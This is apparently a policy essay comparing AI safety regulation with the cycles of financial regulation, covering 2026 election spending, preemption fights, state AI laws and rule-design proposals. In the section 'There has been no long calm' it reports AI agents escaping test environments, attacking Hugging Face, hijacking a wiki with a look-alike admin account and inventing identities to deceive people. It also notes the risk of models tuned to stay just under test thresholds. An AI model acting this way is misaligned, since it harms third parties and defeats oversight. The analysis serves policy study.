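AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to replace the states' AI rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026).

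The network entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all three. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that its biggest bet was a Senate seat in that state. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found the same pattern when she included the cryptocurrency industry's spending. The side that the two industries backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a clear winner.

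Industry got more good news in June, when Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's state legislature, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The two main political networks on opposite sides of the debate over AI rules spent a combined $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. The spending may not have caused his defeat, but it could still make other legislators hesitate to write such a bill.

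The balance of money was very different in finance, where the industry far outspent consumer groups. Gage counts $27.9 million from super PACs that favor lighter AI rules and $44.4 million from those that favor stricter ones. The AI industry is also divided, with Anthropic giving $40 million to a nonprofit that favors stricter rules. In finance, bankers had more trouble getting their way when they disagreed among themselves.

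The election results are still weak evidence that the industry lacks influence. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, which means many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. Most of the Republicans backed by the stricter side's largest network lost too. Financial firms also relied far more on lobbying than on campaign contributions. Blinder's theory predicts that an industry will do badly when the public is paying attention, as it was in 2026. Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. If AI has dropped out of the news by then, the same spending may have more influence.

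### Loosening that success cannot explain

Governments had already become less cautious about AI in 2025. Kraus notes that the Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies, did not use the word "safety" in that year's statement on AI, although it had written a detailed code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

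Kraus blames the Trump administration, rivalry between countries, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success, by which he means profits, useful products and military promise. In 2023, people also heard warnings of human extinction, and then two years passed without a catastrophe. That may have made the warnings less convincing, but there were few binding rules that people could have credited for the calm. The episode resembles the forecast in that calm may have reduced fear, but it was not a case of rules being loosened because they had worked.

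The European Union loosened some of its AI rules before they applied. Its AI Act set strict duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and many of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The duties could not yet have prevented any harm, so nobody could have mistaken their success for a lack of danger. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and some European leaders feared falling further behind the United States and China. The amendment also tightened the law by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people.

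In the United States, opponents of state AI laws have tried several times to override them.

- In 2025 Congress considered blocking most state AI laws without replacing them. The Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1.
- In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) expected to hit California hardest.
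- In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a national framework that would override state laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.
- By October 2026 someone had leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. It would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

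None of these efforts had produced a federal law overriding the states by late November. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states had passed more AI laws after Trump's order. EPIC, a privacy group that has fought every such attempt since December 2025, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

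Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws mostly argue that differing state rules slow innovation and help China, not that state laws have made AI safe. An override does not always loosen the rules, since its effect depends on the federal rules that come with it. When a federal regulator overrode state lending laws in 2004, borrowers lost protection. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, however, Hashim (2026) expects the new Democratic Congress to pass tough safety standards with a narrower override early in 2027. Such a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to overcome a veto.

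### There has been no long calm

The forecast depends on a period without serious AI incidents, but there was one in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat.

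Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They created an account with the administrator's name, but with one letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In another, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities to deceive people.

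The US government also became stricter in practice. It asked Anthropic to restrict access to two new models because of their hacking abilities, and asked OpenAI to limit an early release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). These restrictions were brief, and GPT-5.6 was open to the public by July 9, but a government made complacent by success would have loosened controls instead.

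Incidents do not always lead to lasting rules, though. The near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank did not, probably in part because they cost most voters nothing. The attack on Hugging Face likewise did little harm that ordinary people could feel.

People can also explain an incident away. In the four cases that Anthropic reported, its testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic at first told Congress that this mistake, rather than misaligned goals, best explained what happened, but it later retreated from that position. Moody thinks the word "rogue" obscures the real issues by treating software as if it were a person. A faulty setup is part of the explanation, but if people blame every incident on the setup, they won't take any of them as a warning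 about the models.

Public concern about AI may be less about safety than it appears. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people can oppose a data center over its effect on their electricity bills without worrying about misaligned models, and Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by restricting data center construction while leaving safety rules weak.

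### Why a mistake about AI could be harder to correct

The safety record of one AI model is a poor guide to the next, because capabilities change quickly. Suppose the chance that a new generation of models causes a catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent and doubles with each generation. An observer who does not know this starts as if one generation in 20 had ended in catastrophe, then uses Aizenman's formula to lower the estimate after each generation without one.

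| Generation | True chance of a catastrophe | Observer's estimate beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 3.8% |

The first six generations have a 94 percent chance of passing without a catastrophe. During that time the observer overestimates the risk, so early warnings look exaggerated. The seventh generation is about as dangerous as the first six combined, and it arrives when the observer is least worried. If the danger stayed the same, more quiet years would bring the observer's estimate closer to the truth.

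Nobody knows whether the real risk grows like this, since safeguards may improve along with capabilities. But developers rely partly on past experience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

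AI could also develop too fast for rules to be tightened in time. American regulators needed years to write the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Kraus warns that agreements between countries on AI could take years too, and that there may not be that much time.

A catastrophe could also end the regulatory cycle. Congress could tighten bank rules after each crisis because the government and the economy survived. If people lost control of powerful AI systems, they might have no chance to reverse the loosening or write better rules.

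Even a fairly small chance that an AI disaster is unrecoverable adds up if a country repeatedly loosens its rules and tightens them only after a disaster, as the United States did with banks. If each disaster had a 10 percent chance of being unrecoverable, the country would have a 27 percent chance of suffering an unrecoverable one over three disasters.

If AI causes serious but limited harm before it can cause a catastrophe, governments will have a chance to react, and AI rules could follow a cycle much like the one in banking. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that governments will get this chance, because they revealed dangerous behavior while models were still too limited to do much damage. Governments would lose it if models learned to hide such behavior, or became so much more capable between generations that the first serious accident was too severe to recover from.

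### Will governments do too little or too much?

People worried about AI once often assumed that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. Others found reason to disagree in 2023, when scientists warned publicly of extinction, Britain held a summit on AI safety, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI, all before AI had done much harm. These optimists concluded that governments would tighten the rules as AI became more powerful. They expected capabilities to grow visibly over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate problems and officials time to act on expert advice.

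The optimists were right that AI would attract attention, and the political reaction of 2026 further supports them. But early attention did not guarantee lasting rules. A change of government ended Biden's executive order on AI without a long period of calm beforehand. Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

Others think strict rules are the larger error. The Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a faster medical discovery, and they are as hard to identify as the people saved by a bank rule. Leading the Future's backers add that regulation protects established companies from new competitors.

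Rules written early may also fit the technology badly. Kraus gives the example of a law that requires one round of testing before a model's release. Such a law is based on the assumption that a model stops changing once training ends, but future systems may keep learning while people use them. Revising the law to account for this would fix a flaw in it, even if the change looked like deregulation.

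These arguments are stronger against particular rules than against strictness in general. They also depend on a government being able to correct rules that turn out too strict or too loose, so the case for light rules weakens as an unrecoverable disaster becomes more plausible. METR's reviews suggest that the risk from the models of mid-2026 was low, which supports light rules for those models. The reviews offer much less support for light rules for later models, because METR gave the mid-2026 models' limited abilities as the main reason the risk was low.

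## How to design AI safety rules that last through quiet years

Legislators who expect their rules to weaken can plan for it when they write them. They can start with stricter rules than they think necessary, slow the weakening, or make the rules easier to correct later. Economists and lawyers have proposed ways of doing each, mostly with banks in mind. All of these proposals face the objection that they would preserve bad rules as well as good ones, and a good rule about AI can become a bad one within a year or two.

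### Starting stricter than seems necessary

According to Blinder's theorem, financial rules weaken between crises. Governments can usually pass major reforms only after a crisis or scandal, so he thought they should make the rules "too tough" at that point. He compared this to a firm that pays a fixed cost for each order, so it lets its stock run low and then orders more than it needs that day. The political effort of passing a major law corresponds to that fixed cost.

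Blinder did not calculate how much too tough the rules should be, but a simplified version of his problem has an exact answer. Suppose strictness falls by d points a year and legislators can reset it every T years. Rules that start s points above the ideal are s − dt points above it after t years. Suppose also that the cost of an error is its square, whether the rules are too strict or too lax. The total cost is lowest when the rules spend half the period above the ideal and half below it, which means starting at

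s = dT / 2.

If strictness falls by 1 point a year and legislators can reset it every 20 years, the rules should start 10 points above the ideal. The average harm, measured as the squared distance from the ideal, is then about 33, compared with 133 if the rules start at the ideal. These results change greatly under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Best starting point above the ideal |
|---|---|
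| Strictness falls 1 point a year, reset every 20 years | 10 |
| Same, but lax rules cost four times as much as strict ones | 13.3 |
| Same as the first row, but the ideal rises 1 point a year | 20 |
| Same as the first row, but the ideal falls 1 point a year | 0 |
| Same as the first row, but reset every 2 years | 1 |

For banks, the cost of erring on the strict side looks modest. Blinder cites an international group that used nearly 100 economic models to estimate that Basel III's higher capital requirements would lower output by at most 0.22 percent, after which output would begin to recover. He thought the 2008 crisis could cost the United States more than half a year's output. But he warned that rules can discourage innovation, a loss that is much harder to measure and could eventually be larger.

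That warning matters more for AI, because much of what people hope to gain from it is innovation. More capable models would call for stricter rules, and better safeguards would allow looser ones (third and fourth rows of the table), but nobody knows which will advance faster. Blinder also thought it plausible that an industry fights harder against stricter rules, so extra strictness may partly defeat itself.

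The approach in the last row seems better for a technology that changes quickly, because officials who can correct the rules every two years hardly need to overshoot. They can't rely on crises to provide such regular opportunities. Blinder noted the irony that when regulators succeed in making crises rarer, they also get fewer chances to strengthen regulation.

### Aizenman's four remedies

Aizenman proposed changes to regulators themselves, aimed at the complacency and poor information in his model.

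Aizenman wanted large financial firms to disclose what they own and owe, regularly and in confidence. Before 2008 the US government collected detailed data on large companies' foreign investments but nothing comparable on the risks of investment banks and hedge funds. The size of AIG's commitments seemed to surprise even its regulators.

Disclosure is the most direct way to learn whether a quiet year was due to good safeguards or weak models. AI companies would report what their models attempted and which safeguard stopped them, including near misses. Confidential reports do little to maintain public support for the rules, however, because voters never see them. Public reports can expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, and companies can cite these risks to withhold embarrassing evidence.

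**Independence.** Aizenman would have regulation run by civil servants as independent as central bankers, which should make lobbying and elections matter less. But the Federal Reserve, which is more independent than most regulators, loosened Glass-Steagall before Congress did and eased the rules for midsize banks in 2019. Independent officials can also share the industry's outlook, and voters cannot easily remove them if they are wrong.

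Giving a regulator only one job may help more. Blinder thought this would counter the weakening of rules, because an agency that exists to watch for systemic risk has nothing else to do. The thrift regulator of the 1980s, by contrast, also had to promote the industry's growth. By the same reasoning, a government that wants to promote AI should keep that job out of the agency that oversees safety.

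A single central regulator would keep agencies from leaving difficult problems to each other, and firms from looking for the most lenient agency. Aizenman added that it would make it easier for the public to see how hard officials are working. But a single regulator's mistakes would affect every firm. The regulator of thrifts let insolvent firms grow, while the FDIC handled similar savings banks at much lower cost. With only one regulator, the better policy might never have been tried, and researchers would have had no comparison to learn from. Being able to compare policies matters more in AI, where experts disagree about which rules work.

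**International minimums.** A government that has agreed to minimum standards can't loosen its rules below them without breaking the agreement, which gives officials a reason to resist pressure at home. Common standards also make it harder to move risk to wherever the rules are weakest. By June 2008, AIG had sold guarantees on $307 billion of assets belonging to American and European banks, which helped those banks meet their capital requirements. Aizenman thought AIG could sell this protection so cheaply because it was so weakly regulated.

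Blinder agreed that countries would find it hard to dismantle an agreement they had painstakingly reached. Delaying one is easier, as Britain showed by postponing its final Basel III rules. An international agreement on AI would address the fear of losing a race to China, which no domestic law can do, but it would also be the hardest kind of rule to correct. Countries could make correction easier by agreeing on lasting duties, such as testing models before release, and letting experts choose and revise the tests.

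### Who should pay the regulator?

A legislature can weaken a rule without repealing it by cutting the budget of the agency that enforces it. Funding the agency through a levy on the firms it regulates avoids this. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American securities brokers, gets its $1.3 billion budget from industry fees. Levies can also pay for better staff and keep companies from hiring away the best examiners, as thrifts did.

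A levy can make things worse if firms can choose their regulator. California loosened its thrift rules after many thrifts switched to federal charters and took their fees with them. AI companies should therefore owe the same levy whichever state they are based in. Even then, a levy protects an agency only from budget cuts by the legislature. The Federal Reserve does not depend on Congress for its budget, but its supervision staff still shrank in the years before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

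### Rules that tighten automatically

Tightening a rule usually requires a decision that nobody is eager to make in quiet years. Legislators can avoid the need for one by specifying in advance the conditions that will make the rule stricter.

The best-known precedent is Basel III's countercyclical capital buffer, an extra capital requirement for times when credit is growing too fast. Its suggested size depends on how far a country's total private debt, as a share of annual output, is above its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero until that gap reaches 2 percentage points, then rises steadily to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. At 6 points, the suggested buffer is 1.25 percent.

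The buffer is not fully automatic, because national officials can ignore the guideline. The Federal Reserve adopted its version in 2016 and kept it at zero throughout the boom that ended in 2020. Britain had raised its buffer to 1 percent, so it could cut it to zero in March 2020 to let banks keep lending during the pandemic. A tool like this can be weaker after calm years because officials never switched it on.

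A 1991 American law, written after the thrift crisis, gave regulators less freedom to delay action against failing banks. They must restrict a bank more and more as its capital falls past fixed levels, and they must normally close it within 90 days once its capital drops to 2 percent of assets. This works only if reported capital reveals the trouble in time, which Silicon Valley Bank's did not.

For AI, the trigger could be a model's abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory rules based on capabilities, including required evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how such a rule might work. A model that scores above a set level on a biological risk test would have to undergo further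 tests, and poor results would require more safeguards or block its release.

Such a rule would become stricter as models improved, even if the public had lost interest. It could also relax automatically when a company proved that a safeguard worked, which partly answers the objection about entrenching mistakes. But it would depend on tests, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) points out that there is no settled science of testing advanced models. Tests stop being informative once every model scores near the top, and a certificate may not describe a system that has changed since it was issued. Companies would also have a reason to train models to stay just under the threshold.

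The wording of a trigger also matters. After 2008 the United States barred banks from trading for their own profit but let them trade to serve customers. The trader's intent can determine which category a trade falls in, so Blinder predicted that banks would label more and more trades as customer service. He expected less trouble in Britain, which separated ordinary banking from both kinds of trading. A safety rule that starts when a company "deploys" an AI model has a similar weakness, because the company can use the model internally for months before the rule applies.

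### Should safety laws expire?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, proposes making financial rules easier to change. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), she argues that legislators write financial laws during crises, when they know least about what went wrong, and that these laws are then very hard to repeal. She would have such laws expire after several years unless Congress reviewed and renewed them, and would let regulators grant exemptions and run experiments in the meantime.

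John Coffee of Columbia Law School replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that expiry dates would give the industry a second chance. Investors and taxpayers are a large, scattered group that organizes only after a disaster. By the time a law came up for renewal, most of them would have stopped paying attention, while the banks would still have their lobbyists. The industry could then end the law by blocking its renewal, without having to win a vote for repeal.

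The history of derivatives supports Coffee's argument. Congress has to renew the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's authority periodically, and the 2000 law that renewed it also exempted most private derivatives from regulation. But Romano is right that old rules can do harm, as the caps on deposit interest did by the 1970s.

An expiry date makes more sense for AI laws than for banking laws in one respect, because AI laws are likely to go out of date sooner. But if a law expired and Congress failed to agree on a replacement, the country would have no rule, perhaps just as models became dangerous. A compulsory review that leaves the old rule in force until legislators replace it would keep most of what Romano wants and avoid the outcome Coffee fears, though legislators could ignore the review.

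An expiry date on deregulation can also limit it. The House bill of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for only three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Those who wanted to keep the states out permanently would have had to persuade Congress again.

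### Giving people a reason to defend the rules

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. He found that reforms lasted when they broke up the old arrangements and led new groups to build their businesses or plans around the reform. Good intentions and popularity at the start were not enough to make a reform last.

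The 1986 tax reform lowered rates and closed many special tax breaks. Few organized groups had a particular stake in a simpler tax code, and later Congresses added new breaks. The 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted better. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares, new airlines entered, and existing ones reorganized their routes, so going back would have been costly for many firms. A 1990 program to reduce acid rain gave power companies valuable, tradable permits to pollute, whose value depended on the program's survival.

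Deposit insurance fits this pattern, since banks that once opposed it now benefit from it. The separation of commercial and investment banking lasted while securities firms wanted protection from banks, and ended soon after many of those firms changed their minds. Blinder thought the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on taxpayer bailouts would last for a different reason, which is that no politician would want to be seen voting for bailouts.

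AI safety rules are hard to defend in quiet years because the people they save from a disaster will never know it. Other groups could still have a financial reason to support the rules. Audit firms would earn money from required audits, insurers might base their prices on those audits, and developers that had already paid to comply would want their rivals to do the same. But these groups would defend a useless audit as firmly as a useful one, so legislators should try to build support for a rule's goal rather than for one way of meeting it. For example, they could let several kinds of auditor compete.

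### Stress tests and permanent supervisors

Bank stress tests seem a natural model for AI safety tests because both examine what would happen in conditions that have not yet occurred. A good test can reveal weaknesses even in a quiet year, which makes people less likely to assume that a system is safe because nothing has gone wrong recently.

Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that the first American bank stress tests, in early 2009, were believable because Congress had already provided $700 billion. The Treasury could use that money to strengthen any bank that failed its test and could not raise money elsewhere. Regulators hesitate to publish alarming results unless they have a way to contain the damage. An AI regulator would likewise need a planned response to a failed test, such as the power to delay a release or require better security.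 Without one, officials would be tempted to set a test that everyone passes.

A test can also become outdated while everyone still trusts it. Before 2008, a federal regulator ran stress tests on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge government-backed mortgage companies. Frame, Gerardi and Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that the regulator had never updated the statistical model with new data. Both companies passed, and they later needed about $190 billion from the government. An AI test written into law could become outdated much faster.

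Continuous supervision relies less on any single test. Supervisors can demand documents, question staff and look into whatever worries them, instead of waiting for a scheduled inspection. By 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full-time on each of the country's eight most important banks. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a government could afford similar teams for them. Supervisors could also examine how companies use models before releasing them, which is when the worst known incidents of 2026 happened.

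But supervision is probably the easiest safeguard to weaken in quiet years, because it depends on the judgment of officials and much of it is secret. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many of its problems but did not force it to fix them. Peter Wills, who argues for supervising AI companies in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), lists several precautions against capture. Agencies can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, make them wait before taking industry jobs, and examine the same issue at several companies at once. Fixed deadlines for dealing with serious findings would help with the timidity that Barr described.

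### An industry body under government oversight

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI modeled on FINRA. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, and later required to release a model in the United States. Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan.

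FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can approve, change or reject them. Thomas argues that the same structure would suit AI. Membership would be compulsory, so no company would lose business by being careful. The AI regulator could pay industry salaries and would know what the companies know. It could also change its rules quickly. FINRA's minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Of the proposals from finance, this one best answers the objection that lasting rules entrench mistakes, because Congress would fix the structure and leave the details open to change.

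The obvious danger is that an AI body would be captured by its members. FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI body might have a dozen, all of them rich and powerful. Thomas replies that companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public cannot see, and that a formal process with independent directors would be an improvement. He adds, correctly, that a dozen firms are easier to watch than thousands. But a body that can tighten a rule at once can also loosen it at once, and in a quiet year few people outside the industry would use the 60 days to object.

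The Council on Foreign Relations article compares a body that depends on AI companies' money with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the firms whose securities they rated. It proposes that companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the industry would fund decisions about what counts as safe. An article for the Cato Institute proposes separate private bodies for subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risks, each supervised by a federal agency. Competing bodies might find better tests, but companies might also choose the body with the easiest tests, so the article also proposes a common federal minimum.

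According to the Cato article, the SEC of the 1930s was supposed to stay in the background while the financial industry regulated itself. One SEC chairman compared the agency's power to a shotgun kept behind the door. Congress greatly expanded that power in 1975, after the industry's own enforcement proved inadequate. The article treats this drift toward government control as a warning, because it brought back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The drift is also a rare case of financial oversight growing tighter over decades, perhaps partly because the SEC already existed and could take over more of the work.

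In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts an industry body only as part of a larger system. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups went further in a letter to the Senate that September, insisting on binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, worry more about locking in bad rules. They want governments to build expertise, gather information and prepare flexible powers now, but hold off on burdensome rules until the need is clearer. This costs companies little, and a prepared government could act faster after a warning. But an agency that mostly prepares has few visible achievements, which makes it an easy target for budget cuts after several quiet years. The plan would be safer if a levy funded the agency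 and it had some power that takes effect without a new law.

### What the three state laws contain

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main American laws on the safety of advanced AI models. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, finds them very similar, except that only Illinois requires audits. All three rely mainly on disclosure, though large developers must also follow the safety plans they publish.

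| Feature | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Levy | Large developers share the cost of running the law |
| Review | Yearly state report from 2029, with any recommended updates |
| Expiry date | None |
| Automatic tightening | None based on tests of a model's abilities |
| Internal use of models | Regular confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |

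The audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are weaker than they sound. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law and followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good enough. A company can also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. This disclosure rule would not have stopped companies from revising their voluntary policies as they have, but it would make such revisions harder to hide.

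The law's definition of a reportable incident also excludes many of the incidents regulators would learn most from. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. The fines are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so even the higher fine is less than 0.6 percent of a year's revenue.

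Some thresholds will become stricter or looser without anyone deciding that they should. Because the revenue threshold is a fixed sum, inflation will gradually bring in smaller companies, as it does with the fixed thresholds Bowman criticized in banking. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. More models will pass that threshold as companies spend more on training, but a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall below it. The yearly report gives Illinois a regular occasion to adjust the thresholds, and California's law likewise calls for yearly advice on updating its definitions, though the legislature in each state would still have to make the changes.

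Broad support is one reason to expect the Illinois law to last. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, and lists sponsors from both parties. But the 1999 repeal of Glass-Steagall's limits also passed by large bipartisan majorities, so agreement in one year doesn't guarantee agreement in the next. The audits will create a group of firms with a stake in the law, but not until 2028.

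Having three similar state laws also offers some protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. If one state repealed its law, companies would still have to obey the other two, although only Illinois requires audits, so repeal there would end the state audit requirement. Congress could override all three laws with a single act. Illinois lets companies follow federal rules instead of its own only if those rules are about as strict and include independent audits, but that condition would not bind Congress. The coalition that wrote to the Senate asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Congress and the states would then both have to loosen their rules to free companies from them. However, companies would also have to live with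 any state's mistakes until that state corrected them.
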